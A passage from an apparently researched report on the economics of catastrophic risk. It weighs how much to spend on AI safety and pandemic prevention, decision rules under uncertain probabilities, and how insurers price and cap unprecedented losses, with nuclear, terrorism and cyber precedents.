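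Counting all ten years reduces the best baseline budget to zero, and it stays at zero until the initial risk reaches about 2.4%. The same correction would move many more of the random runs to zero. The corrected calculation still supports spending at higher risks. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected budget is about 8% of GDP.

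One can also check the claim about 1% of GDP without the model. Spending that much for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so at $10 million per life, it has to lower the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk or a sixtieth of a 5% risk. In Jones's baseline, this spending would remove about a thirtieth of the risk, so it is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work achieves more per dollar than he assumed. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a third of that amount, about $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify." It would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points over ten years.

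A result from information security gives a rough ceiling. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, because the last bits of vulnerability cost too much to remove. The same ceiling applies to Jones's formula when the costs of every year are counted. If the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed, the preventable loss is $50,000 per person, and 37% of that is about 2% of GDP a year for ten years.

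Some published figures are much larger because they measure the most it would be worth paying to eliminate a risk completely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. No one is offering a way to eliminate the risk, so this figure can't serve as a budget until someone estimates how much the spending would reduce it.

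### Catastrophe prevention for people now alive

People who argue for preventing human extinction often point to the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can't use this argument. Taken seriously, it would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would not accept, such as building self-sufficient underground colonies for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more prevention than governments pay for.

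In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, based on published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The package, they expect, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

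Shulman and Thornley multiply the 0.1-point reduction in risk by each American's chance of dying if a catastrophe occurs, at least five in nine, and by the population of 330 million. The result is about 181,500 lives saved on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion. This is well above the cost, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

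Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many possible versions of the world and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package would still break even at about 0.06 points. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of death by about 0.005 points, while Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of about 0.055. Their package passes by a clear margin largely because they assume that each dollar lowers the risk of death about 12 times as much. Neither Jones's assumption nor theirs comes from data on what such spending has achieved.

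The package also mixes different kinds of items. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it, so the total is little help in judging whether that part is worth buying. The case for the pandemic measures is the strongest because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. When a proposal would also help against a kind of disaster that has happened before, its supporters can base their case on that record and treat protection against the unprecedented version as a bonus.

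### When the worst outcomes dominate

All these calculations treat the loss as a single large number. But a disaster could cause a range of losses, and the average loss depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the losses grow. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate the average.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people know little. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve, on which extreme events are very rare, and that analysts have to estimate its width from limited data. Allowing for the chance that the curve is wider than they estimate produces a different curve with a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount eliminates it.

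Weitzman combined this with the idea that a dollar is worth more to people who have less. For example, suppose that each further tenfold fall in living standards is 100 times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar 1,000 times as valuable. Each deeper disaster then adds ten times as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The total grows without limit, so society should apparently give up almost anything for protection. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem." If each fall instead makes the dollar only ten times as valuable, each deeper disaster adds a tenth as much as the last, and the total approaches a finite limit.

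He knew that a real budget can't be infinite, so he set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to a value for civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the calculation has to include disasters that destroy up to 99% of consumption, or up to 99.9% if it is 1,000 times. The minimum makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on the value of civilization, which nobody knows how to measure. Jones's model has the same weakness. It treats extinction as the loss of the people now alive, at $10 million each, and counting just one future generation nearly doubles his baseline budget.

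Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs strong conditions. One is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In that case, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit the Earth, which no real society would do. The tail also has to be very fat, or people very averse to risk. Nordhaus measured the tail using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With such a tail, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least about 4 on the standard scale, whereas Jones and Weitzman both use 2.

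Nordhaus's data are good evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but weaker evidence about a new kind of disaster, because every country in the sample survived and most could trade with others that were doing better. His other objection, that the theorem describes how bad things might get but doesn't include any policy, is harder to answer. For example, if nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, their enormous expected harm is no reason to spend more on stopping asteroids.

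He also suggests a practical test. Suppose a city bans building within 100 meters of a fault line, after considering earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. It can repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the best distance stays near 100 meters, the city can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, the analysis has no stable answer, and the choice of cutoff determines the policy.

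Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer in their views than the theorem's name suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested the argument by putting fat-tailed distributions into a climate model. The tail strongly affected the results, but under some plausible assumptions the discount rate also mattered.

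### Several catastrophes at once

Jones considers AI almost in isolation. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows why that can mislead when the sums are large. In their example, society faces two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption. Preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption, now and in the future, and costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone.

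But preventing both is worth only 60% of consumption, because people who have already given up a large part of their income feel further sacrifices more. Once they have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, less than the 35% it costs. They should prevent one catastrophe and accept the risk of the other, even though the two are identical.

Choosing catastrophes to prevent one at a time can also lead to the wrong plan. In another example, with three catastrophes, the first is the best single one to prevent, but the best overall plan is to prevent only the other two. Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. With moderate risk aversion, society should prevent five of them, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With higher risk aversion,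 it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

None of this matters much for a few small projects. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost little more than 0.1% of US GDP a year, so it would hardly change what other protection the country can afford. An AI safety budget of 8% of GDP would change what else the country can afford, so its supporters would have to show what it is worth alongside spending on pandemics, nuclear war and everything else.

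### Deciding without trusted probabilities

If nobody trusts the probabilities, an organization can instead use minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The $200 million measure in the earlier example, which halves the probability of a $100 billion disaster, breaks even if that probability is 0.4% a year. This threshold doesn't help if experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 5%. A second, larger measure might cost $2 billion a year and cut the probability by 90%. The table shows each measure's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars a year.

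| Option | Total if the probability is 0.01% | Total if it is 5% | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| $200 million measure | 205 | 2,700 | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| $2 billion measure | 2,001 | 2,500 | 1,991 | 0 | 1,991 |

Minimax regret favors the $200 million measure, which is never more than $200 million worse than the best choice. Someone who looked only at the worst case, a 5% probability, would buy the $2 billion measure, because its total of $2.5 billion is then the lowest.

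The rule requires setting the ends of the range, though not assigning probabilities to the values within it. If one expert persuades the others to include a 20% chance, the largest regret of the $200 million measure rises to $6.2 billion, and the rule selects the $2 billion measure instead. An advocate of the larger measure can therefore prevail by widening the range, without showing that the danger is likely.

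*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a case where the main uncertainty is what safety work achieves. In its model, a regulator must commit to a fixed split of an AI company's computing power among safety research, research on stronger models, and customers before knowing how productive the safety research will be. Among the splits Gan tested, committing early did only slightly worse than choosing with full knowledge, unless the safety work also made the models more capable. The conditions under which taking computing power from customers meant a smaller loss than taking it from research on stronger models were the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still be able to agree on where the resources for protection should come from.

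In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts test a plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify what the failures have in common, and change the plan to cope with them. For the $200 million measure, they would find that it fails when it cuts the probability by only 5% and the disaster has less than a 4% chance each year. A planner might respond by paying first for tests of whether the measure works and agreeing in advance what results would justify buying it. The method helps planners improve a plan, but they still have to decide how many failures to accept and how much to pay to avoid them.

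The precautionary principle relies least on probabilities. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone must still work out which measures are cost-effective. Stronger versions require protection whenever serious harm is possible, or require the proponents of a new technology to prove that it is safe.

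The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. A ban on a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A strong precautionary principle therefore forbids both the drug and the ban, and people who think it gives clear advice are usually considering only one of the dangers. Delaying AI, for example, could also delay medical advances. In an earlier model that Jones describes in his slides, a fairly cautious society would accept at most about a 2% chance of extinction in return for much faster economic growth. If AI would also halve death rates, the same society would accept about 25%.

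Sunstein's objection is strongest against precautions that stop or slow a technology, and weaker against those that only cost money, such as stockpiles or safety research. He has defended a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which allows governments to guard against the worst case as long as they also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

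## How do insurers price a risk without a loss record?

A government that doesn't trust any probability estimate for a danger can still choose a policy by a rule such as minimax regret, but an insurer asked to cover the same danger has to set a price. The premium has up to four parts: the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, the cost of the capital it holds in case of a bad year, and an extra charge for ambiguity.

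Suppose a company wants a policy that pays $100 million if an unprecedented disaster happens, and experts put the chance at between 0.1% and 1% a year. At the midpoint, 0.55%, the expected loss is $550,000 a year, but the insurer can't pay a $100 million claim out of a $550,000 premium, so it needs capital in reserve. Its other policies are unlikely to produce their worst losses in the same year, so suppose it needs only $20 million more than it already holds. If capital costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge another $1.6 million a year on top of the expected loss.

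| Part of the premium | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.55% of $100 million | $550,000 |
| Cost of capital | 8% of $20 million | $1,600,000 |
| Expenses | Assumed | $350,000 |
| Ambiguity charge | Expected loss at 1% instead of 0.55% | $450,000 |
| Total | | $2,950,000 |

The capital costs nearly three times the expected loss at the midpoint, and more than the expected loss even if the most pessimistic expert is right. The premium would equal the expected loss only if the disaster had a 2.95% chance each year, so a high premium doesn't show that the insurer thinks the disaster is likely. Prevention also saves the customer little on the premium. Halving the probability would lower the expected loss by $275,000, which would reduce the premium by less than a tenth unless the insurer also decided that it needed less capital.

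### The safety-first rule

Under the safety-first rule, an insurer begins by choosing the highest chance of ruin it will accept, for example 0.5% a year. It then works out how much capital would keep it within that limit after adding the new policy. Only then does it set a price. Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, write the premium, leaving out expenses, as

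premium = expected loss + y × (Z₁ − Z₀),

where y is the yearly cost of capital, Z₀ is the capital the insurer needs without the policy, and Z₁ is the capital it needs with it. In the example, y is 8% and the difference is $20 million.

Investors who own shares in many companies might prefer an insurer to worry less about ruin. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, point out that the insurer's managers can't spread their risk this way, because their careers suffer if the company fails. Regulators also look more closely at an insurer that has written too many policies for its assets.

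The rule still needs a probability. Suppose a new insurer sells only the $100 million policy. If the chance of a claim is 0.1%, the insurer meets a 0.5% limit with no capital. If the chance is 1%, it needs almost the full $100 million, and holding that capital costs about $8 million a year. The premium before expenses should be about $100,000 or about $9 million, depending on which expert is right. The problem is milder for an insurer with many other policies.

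### Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe models

Before 1992, many insurers based their hurricane probabilities on recent losses. Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida that August, and several insurers and reinsurers failed. Dietz and Niehörster attribute the failures mainly to reliance on loss data from the previous two decades. Those decades had been unusually quiet, averaging 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year, compared with 2.2 from 1944 to 1991. The value of the property that insurers covered had also been changing, so even an accurate count of past claims would have been a poor guide to future losses.

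Catastrophe models became widely used after Hurricane Andrew. Kunreuther (1998) explains in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* that these models simulate many possible disasters, including ones nobody has seen, such as a storm like Andrew hitting downtown Miami. For each simulated storm, the model estimates the damage from the storm's strength and the location and construction of the insured buildings, then applies the terms of the policies. The results give the insurer an average annual loss and the probability that claims will exceed any given amount.

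Insurers can use models to price a storm worse than any on record, but different models give very different answers. For a Florida hurricane bad enough to occur only once in 250 years, Dietz and Niehörster cite insured-loss estimates from the three leading modeling companies that range from $54 billion to $151 billion. The models are based on a small record. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) notes that the standard database of Atlantic hurricanes striking the United States has about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Climate change may also make future conditions different from those in which these storms occurred.

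Hurricanes are still a favorable case, because modelers can check storm frequency and roof strength separately. Gen Re argues that for the largest AI and cyber events, a model will still produce a figure, but from a distribution that somebody has assumed instead of estimated.

### Turning imagined events into limits

European regulation makes the safety-first rule compulsory. *Ambiguity and insurance* (Walker and Dietz, 2012) reports that the EU's Solvency II directive requires insurers to hold enough capital to keep their chance of ruin within one year to 0.5%. In effect, an insurer must be able to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. No insurer has 200 years of relevant claims, so insurers have to rely on models and judgment to estimate that loss.

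A capital rule with a 1-in-200 (0.5%) annual cutoff can miss an unprecedented risk. If experts agree that a disaster has a 0.1% annual chance, it falls beyond the cutoff, and an insurer exposed to nothing else would need no capital for it. Ten such independent disasters have a combined annual chance of about 1%, so an insurer covering all of them would need capital. If it had thought of only one of them, it would still calculate that it needed none.

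Lloyd's, the London insurance market, also uses scenarios that do not depend on a probability cutoff. Every syndicate that sells insurance there must estimate its losses from a set of imagined events. Lloyd's adds up the estimates to see how much the whole market could lose. The 2026 list in Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* includes two consecutive Atlantic windstorms, a California earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. The cyber scenarios in 2022 involved a power outage, widespread malware and the failure of a cloud computing provider, according to Intelligent Insurer's *CyberCube unveils new cyber scenarios for Lloyd's market*.

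The estimates also restrict how much business a syndicate can take on. Under Lloyd's guidelines, the estimated loss before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of the syndicate's assessed capital needs plus its profit for most scenarios. A syndicate near that limit has to sell less cover for the event, however unlikely it thinks the event is. Insurers also set their own limits. Kunreuther gives the example of an insurer that will accept at most $250 million of losses from one earthquake zone.

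Policy wording can also reduce an insurer's potential loss. In the Gen Re example of the corrupted coding assistant, limiting each claim from such an event to $100,000 would reduce the largest possible loss from $8 billion to $400 million. The insurer still has to price the remaining cover.

### How much do professionals charge for ambiguity?

Researchers have studied this by asking insurance professionals to price invented policies. For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) surveyed North American actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, and received 469 usable replies from actuaries averaging 14 years' experience. The actuaries priced a warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. They were told that their best estimate of the failure rate was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Some read that experts agreed on the figure, and others that experts disagreed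 so much that the figure deserved no confidence. The questionnaire also varied whether the parts would fail independently or all together because of a manufacturing flaw.

The table shows the expected loss as an average percentage of the price. An actuary who charged exactly the expected loss would be at 100%, and a lower percentage means a higher price relative to the expected loss.

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
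|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | 85% | 56% |
| All parts fail together | 60% | 36% |

In an unprecedented catastrophe, experts usually disagree about the probability and the losses arrive together. In one such scenario, actuaries priced insurance on 100,000 computers that had a 1% chance of all failing, so the expected loss was $1 each. Kunreuther and colleagues report that the median actuary charged about $1.22 per computer when the probability was clear and about $11 when it was ambiguous. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. All six actuaries who refused to insure at all had ambiguous versions.

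Seventy of the actuaries wrote down their reasoning, and nearly all started from the expected loss. Twenty charged that amount, while the rest raised it, often without explaining by how much or why. One actuary pricing a 35% chance of losing $100,000 charged $35,000 when the probability was clear, but multiplied that by 1.25 for a "conf factor" and charged $43,750 when it was ambiguous. Others complained that the questionnaire didn't say how much the company could afford to lose, which they would have needed to apply the safety-first rule.

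Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to sell a policy and at what price. They contacted 190 insurance companies and received 171 replies from 43 of them. One question concerned an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. The average premium was $17,500 when the probability and size of the loss were both clear, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

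Reinsurers showed the same pattern, though only 123 of the 1,390 contacted gave valid answers. In interviews, some reinsurers distinguished between kinds of ambiguity. If experts disagreed, these reinsurers would probably sell the cover at a higher price. If they suspected that they were missing an important fact, they tended to refuse to sell at any price, perhaps because the customer might know it.

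In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) tested whether open disagreement raises prices more than a vague estimate. They asked 80 US insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, to price cover for homes against flood, hurricane or fire. A damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two modeling firms either agreed on a 1% probability of damage, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. The average annual premium was $1,281 when both firms estimated 1%. It was 25% higher when they agreed on the range and 30% higher when they disagreed.

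The gap between 25% and 30% could easily be chance. Insurers seemed to charge more for flood and hurricane cover when the firms disagreed than when their estimates were vague, but those differences were not statistically significant. For fire, they charged less when the firms disagreed, even though they had less faith in those firms' competence. The study therefore doesn't establish which kind of ambiguity insurers dislike more.

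The headline percentages may also exaggerate how much insurers dislike either kind of ambiguity. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the estimates would charge 25% more than for a 1% risk, even without any aversion to ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the average expected loss from each premium to allow for this, but they used $1,125 where their own formula gives $1,250. With the correct figure, the average charge above the expected loss is about $860 for the vague range and $820 for disagreement, compared with $630 when the firms agreed. Insurers probably still charge for ambiguity, but less than the headline percentages suggest.

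### What the invented policies leave out

Invented policies let researchers change the ambiguity while keeping everything else the same. Hogarth and Kunreuther explain that real markets seldom offer such a comparison, because two policies that differ in ambiguity nearly always differ in other ways too. They give the example of a television manufacturer that promised to pay for its customers' sets if Belgium won the 1986 soccer World Cup. It spent about $30,000 to insure against a $300,000 loss. Bookmakers were offering odds of 25 to 1, so the premium was more than two and a half times the expected loss. The premium doesn't show how much of the difference was for ambiguity and how much for expenses, capital or profit. The same difficulty affects catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on disaster risk. Dietz and Niehörster cite a typical price for US windstorms of 3.3 times the expected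 loss.

The surveys are good evidence that professionals recommend higher prices when they distrust a probability, but not of what customers end up paying. The respondents had no money at stake and no competitor offering a lower price, and most of the people approached for the older surveys did not reply. Bradley points out that an insurer in a competitive market has to take the going price, so it mainly uses its own calculation to decide whether to sell at that price and how much cover to sell.

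### Calculating the ambiguity charge

Simon Dietz and his co-authors have tried to replace rough multipliers with a calculation. In Walker and Dietz, the insurer has several models and doesn't know which is right, so it holds enough capital to keep its chance of ruin below the limit under every model. The premium is the sum of the expected loss, a charge for ordinary risk and a charge for ambiguity, which usually grows as the models disagree more. The new insurer with a single $100 million policy must hold almost the full $100 million in capital if just one expert estimates the risk at 1%.

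This is very cautious, so Dietz and Niehörster use a softer version. The insurer gives a weight α to the highest estimated chance of ruin and 1 − α to the lowest, and requires that

α × highest + (1 − α) × lowest ≤ limit.

With estimates of 1% and 0.1% and a limit of 0.5%, the single-policy insurer needs no capital if α is below about 0.44 and almost $100 million if α is above it. For real portfolios, required capital changes more gradually with α because they contain losses of many sizes.

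Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to about 5 million homes in Florida using 15 hurricane models. They assumed a 10% annual cost of capital and a 1-in-200-year limit. Giving equal weight to the best and worst cases produced a total premium of $11.3 billion, with $3.8 billion for expected losses and $7.5 billion for capital. Giving all the weight to the worst case raised the total to $13.6 billion.

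The common practice of blending the models by averaging their probabilities gave lower premiums than the equal-weight rule. To match that rule, an insurer would have had to raise those premiums by about 15% in Florida, and by 30% in a second test on homes in Dominica. An actuary who multiplies a blended price by 1.25 may therefore be partly making up for caution that the averaging removed.

Bradley objects that such rules don't say which models to include. If an insurer includes every proposed model, the worst case may lead to a price that no customer would pay. If it includes only the best few, it ignores much of its uncertainty. Averaging the models doesn't solve the problem, because the record of large hurricanes is too short to show which ones should get more weight.

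One proposal is to rank progressively wider probability ranges by how confident scientists are that each contains the true value. For example, scientists might have low confidence that the probability of a loss is exactly 0.3%, medium confidence that it is between 0.2% and 0.5%, and high confidence that it is between 0.1% and 1%. The insurer decides how much confidence it needs and bases its price on the highest probability in the corresponding range. It can require more confidence when more is at stake, so it might use 0.5% to price a small policy and 1% to price one that could bankrupt the company.

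Bradley's method gives insurers a reason to pay for research, since better evidence can narrow the range and lower the price even if the best estimate stays the same. The method is harder to use when an event has never happened, because scientists have little basis for saying how much more confidence a wider range deserves. The insurer may then have to choose a multiplier by judgment again.

### Is the charge a bias?

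When an insurer sells many similar policies, charging for ambiguity makes sense even under the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose it sells 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. It expects 100 claims and will usually have between 80 and 120. Now suppose two equally credible experts disagree, one putting the chance at 0.5% and the other at 1.5%. The insurer still expects 100 claims, but it will probably have either about 50 or about 150. It needs more capital in case there are 150, and the cost of that capital justifies a higher premium.

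This argument fails when a single event would trigger all the policies at once. The insurer then faces one large bet, and if the probability of a loss is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the overall chance is 1%. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that under the standard theory, the price should be the same whether or not the experts agree. The actuaries in their study charged much more for ambiguity in this case too. Most unprecedented catastrophes would cause many losses at once, so insurers need another justification for the extra charge.

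The winner's curse is one possible reason to charge more for an uncertain risk. If ten insurers estimate the same risk and the cheapest gets the business, the winner is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. The more uncertain the probability, the larger that mistake may be, so each insurer should add something to its price. An insurer may also suspect that all of its models leave something out. Dietz and Niehörster accept a rough multiplier to cover such omissions, but would prefer to calculate the rest of the charge.

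The safety-first rule can also justify a charge, but only if it is sensible to limit the chance of ruin under a pessimistic model. Walker and Dietz leave open whether this is rational for a company. The rule may benefit shareholders less than managers who fear for their jobs.

Insurers can mistakenly charge for the same ambiguity more than once. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may not realize that the actuary has already raised the price to account for it. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% in turn, the price nearly doubles. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that each party disclose its adjustment, so that the company can see how much it is charging for ambiguity and decide whether it meant to charge that much.

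## When do insurers refuse a risk, and who pays then?

Insurers sometimes refuse to cover a risk at any price, or cover only a small part of what the customer could lose. The remaining loss then falls on the company responsible, its competitors, taxpayers or the victims.

Baruch Berliner published the classical tests of insurability in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of them. Losses should happen by chance, often enough to be predictable, and at a moderate average cost. The insurer should be able to survive the largest possible loss. The customer shouldn't know much more about the danger than the insurer. The premium and the limits on cover must suit both sides, and the law and public policy must allow the sale. The paper's own shorter list adds that losses should be independent of one another.

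An unprecedented catastrophe fails several of these tests. Correlated losses and limited capacity usually matter more than the most obvious problem, the missing loss record. Capacity is the largest loss that an insurer, or the whole market, can and will cover.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million and have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy per year. The table shows roughly what the insurer would have to charge, before expenses, if capital costs 8% a year and the insurer wants to be almost sure of paying every claim.

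| What the insurer faces | Premium per policy |
|---|---|
| A known 1% chance, with independent claims | $10,200 |
| Estimates from 0.5% to 2%, with independent claims, priced at 2% | $20,300 |
| A known 1% chance that all the policies pay at once | Over $80,000 |

In the third case, the insurer knows the exact probability but still has to charge eight times the expected loss. It also has to raise more than $9 billion of capital for a single product, and investors may be unwilling to supply it. Better data wouldn't solve these problems, though it would help in the second case.

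### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents, but they were willing to pool capital and offer $60 million of cover per plant. A 1957 government study put property damage from the worst accident it considered at $7 billion. Insurers could price the first $60 million but had no way to cover the rest.

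Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. It required the operators of large reactors to buy the private insurance and promised up to $500 million of federal money on top. It also capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case estimate. Victims of a larger accident would have had to ask Congress for help.

In 1975, Congress began to replace the federal money with an industry pool. After a serious accident anywhere in the country, every operator would owe up to $5 million for each of its reactors. By 1982 there were 80 reactors, enough for the pool to replace the federal money completely. Congress later raised the payments.

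| | Private insurance | Industry pool | Federal indemnity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 2024 | $500 million | About $16 billion | None | Over $16 billion |

Nearly all the growth in cover has come from the operators' promises to one another. Trout notes that the maximum that insurers themselves will cover has barely risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Insurers have become more confident and pass less of the risk to reinsurers, even though loss data remain scarce. But they would still cover only a small part of the losses from a disaster.

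### Terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks, in the United States and elsewhere, had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers had to pay $32.5 billion of that, then the largest insured loss in history.

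Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the withdrawal of cover halted construction and grounded aircraft.

Before the attacks, insurers covered catastrophic terrorism at no extra charge. Afterward they refused to cover it, even though they had more information about the risk. They refused partly because they now believed such losses could happen, and partly because they had less capital to pay for another one.

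In November 2002, Congress created a government backstop for terrorism insurance. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses. Under the terms in force since 2020, the backstop applies if the Treasury certifies an attack and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe any more.

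The government collects no premium in advance, but it can recover some of its money afterward through a surcharge on commercial policies. Congress has made the backstop less generous since 2003, when the deductible was 7% and the government's share was 90%. A market for terrorism models has also appeared since the attacks. According to Trout, underwriters have great doubts about these models but consider them better than nothing.

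### Do insurers price the dangers they recognize?

Trout concludes from such cases that insurers price a novel risk competently once they recognize it, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but fail badly when a risk has never occurred to them. If he is right, insurers should be able to price at least some catastrophic AI risks, because people have been describing them for years. Trout has an interest in that conclusion because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, although the company did not fund the paper.

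His main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. They usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the WannaCry cyberattack caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya caused about $3 billion, yet the American cyber insurance industry had a loss ratio of only 32.4% that year. Among insurers that took on the largest and most complex cyber risks between 2015 and 2017, only the worst-hit 5% paid out more than they collected. Even they rarely paid out more than 130% of premiums, and they usually recovered within a year or two. A faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports suggested that premiums had not risen much as a result.

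These figures show that insurers have priced ordinary cyber losses well, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a cyber catastrophe on the scale that modelers fear hasn't happened. One estimate from 2023 puts the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year event in the United States at $30 billion, ten times the loss from NotPetya. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million of premiums a year and pays $32 million in ordinary claims, but also faces a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $5 billion. Its true average loss ratio is 82%, but it has a 90% chance of reporting 32% every year for ten years.

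The nuclear evidence has a similar weakness. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while the *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one meltdown in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 study as showing that the insurers were closer. But premiums also have to cover capital costs and expenses, so a probability inferred from them can easily be too high. The insurers made money on reactors by charging high premiums and limiting their potential payouts, which didn't require an accurate probability.

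The failures don't fit the theory neatly either. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses. But many of those insurers had also thought of pandemics. They failed to write a clear exclusion and believed their policies didn't cover pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

After a loss, it is easy to decide that nobody had recognized the risk. Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, because criminals exploited people's fear and the security gaps left by the sudden move to remote work. He therefore counts these losses as a failure to foresee the pandemic's side effects. Someone who counted them as cyber losses would conclude that insurers had mispriced a known danger. Likewise, American insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 but hadn't imagined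 an attack on the scale of September 11.

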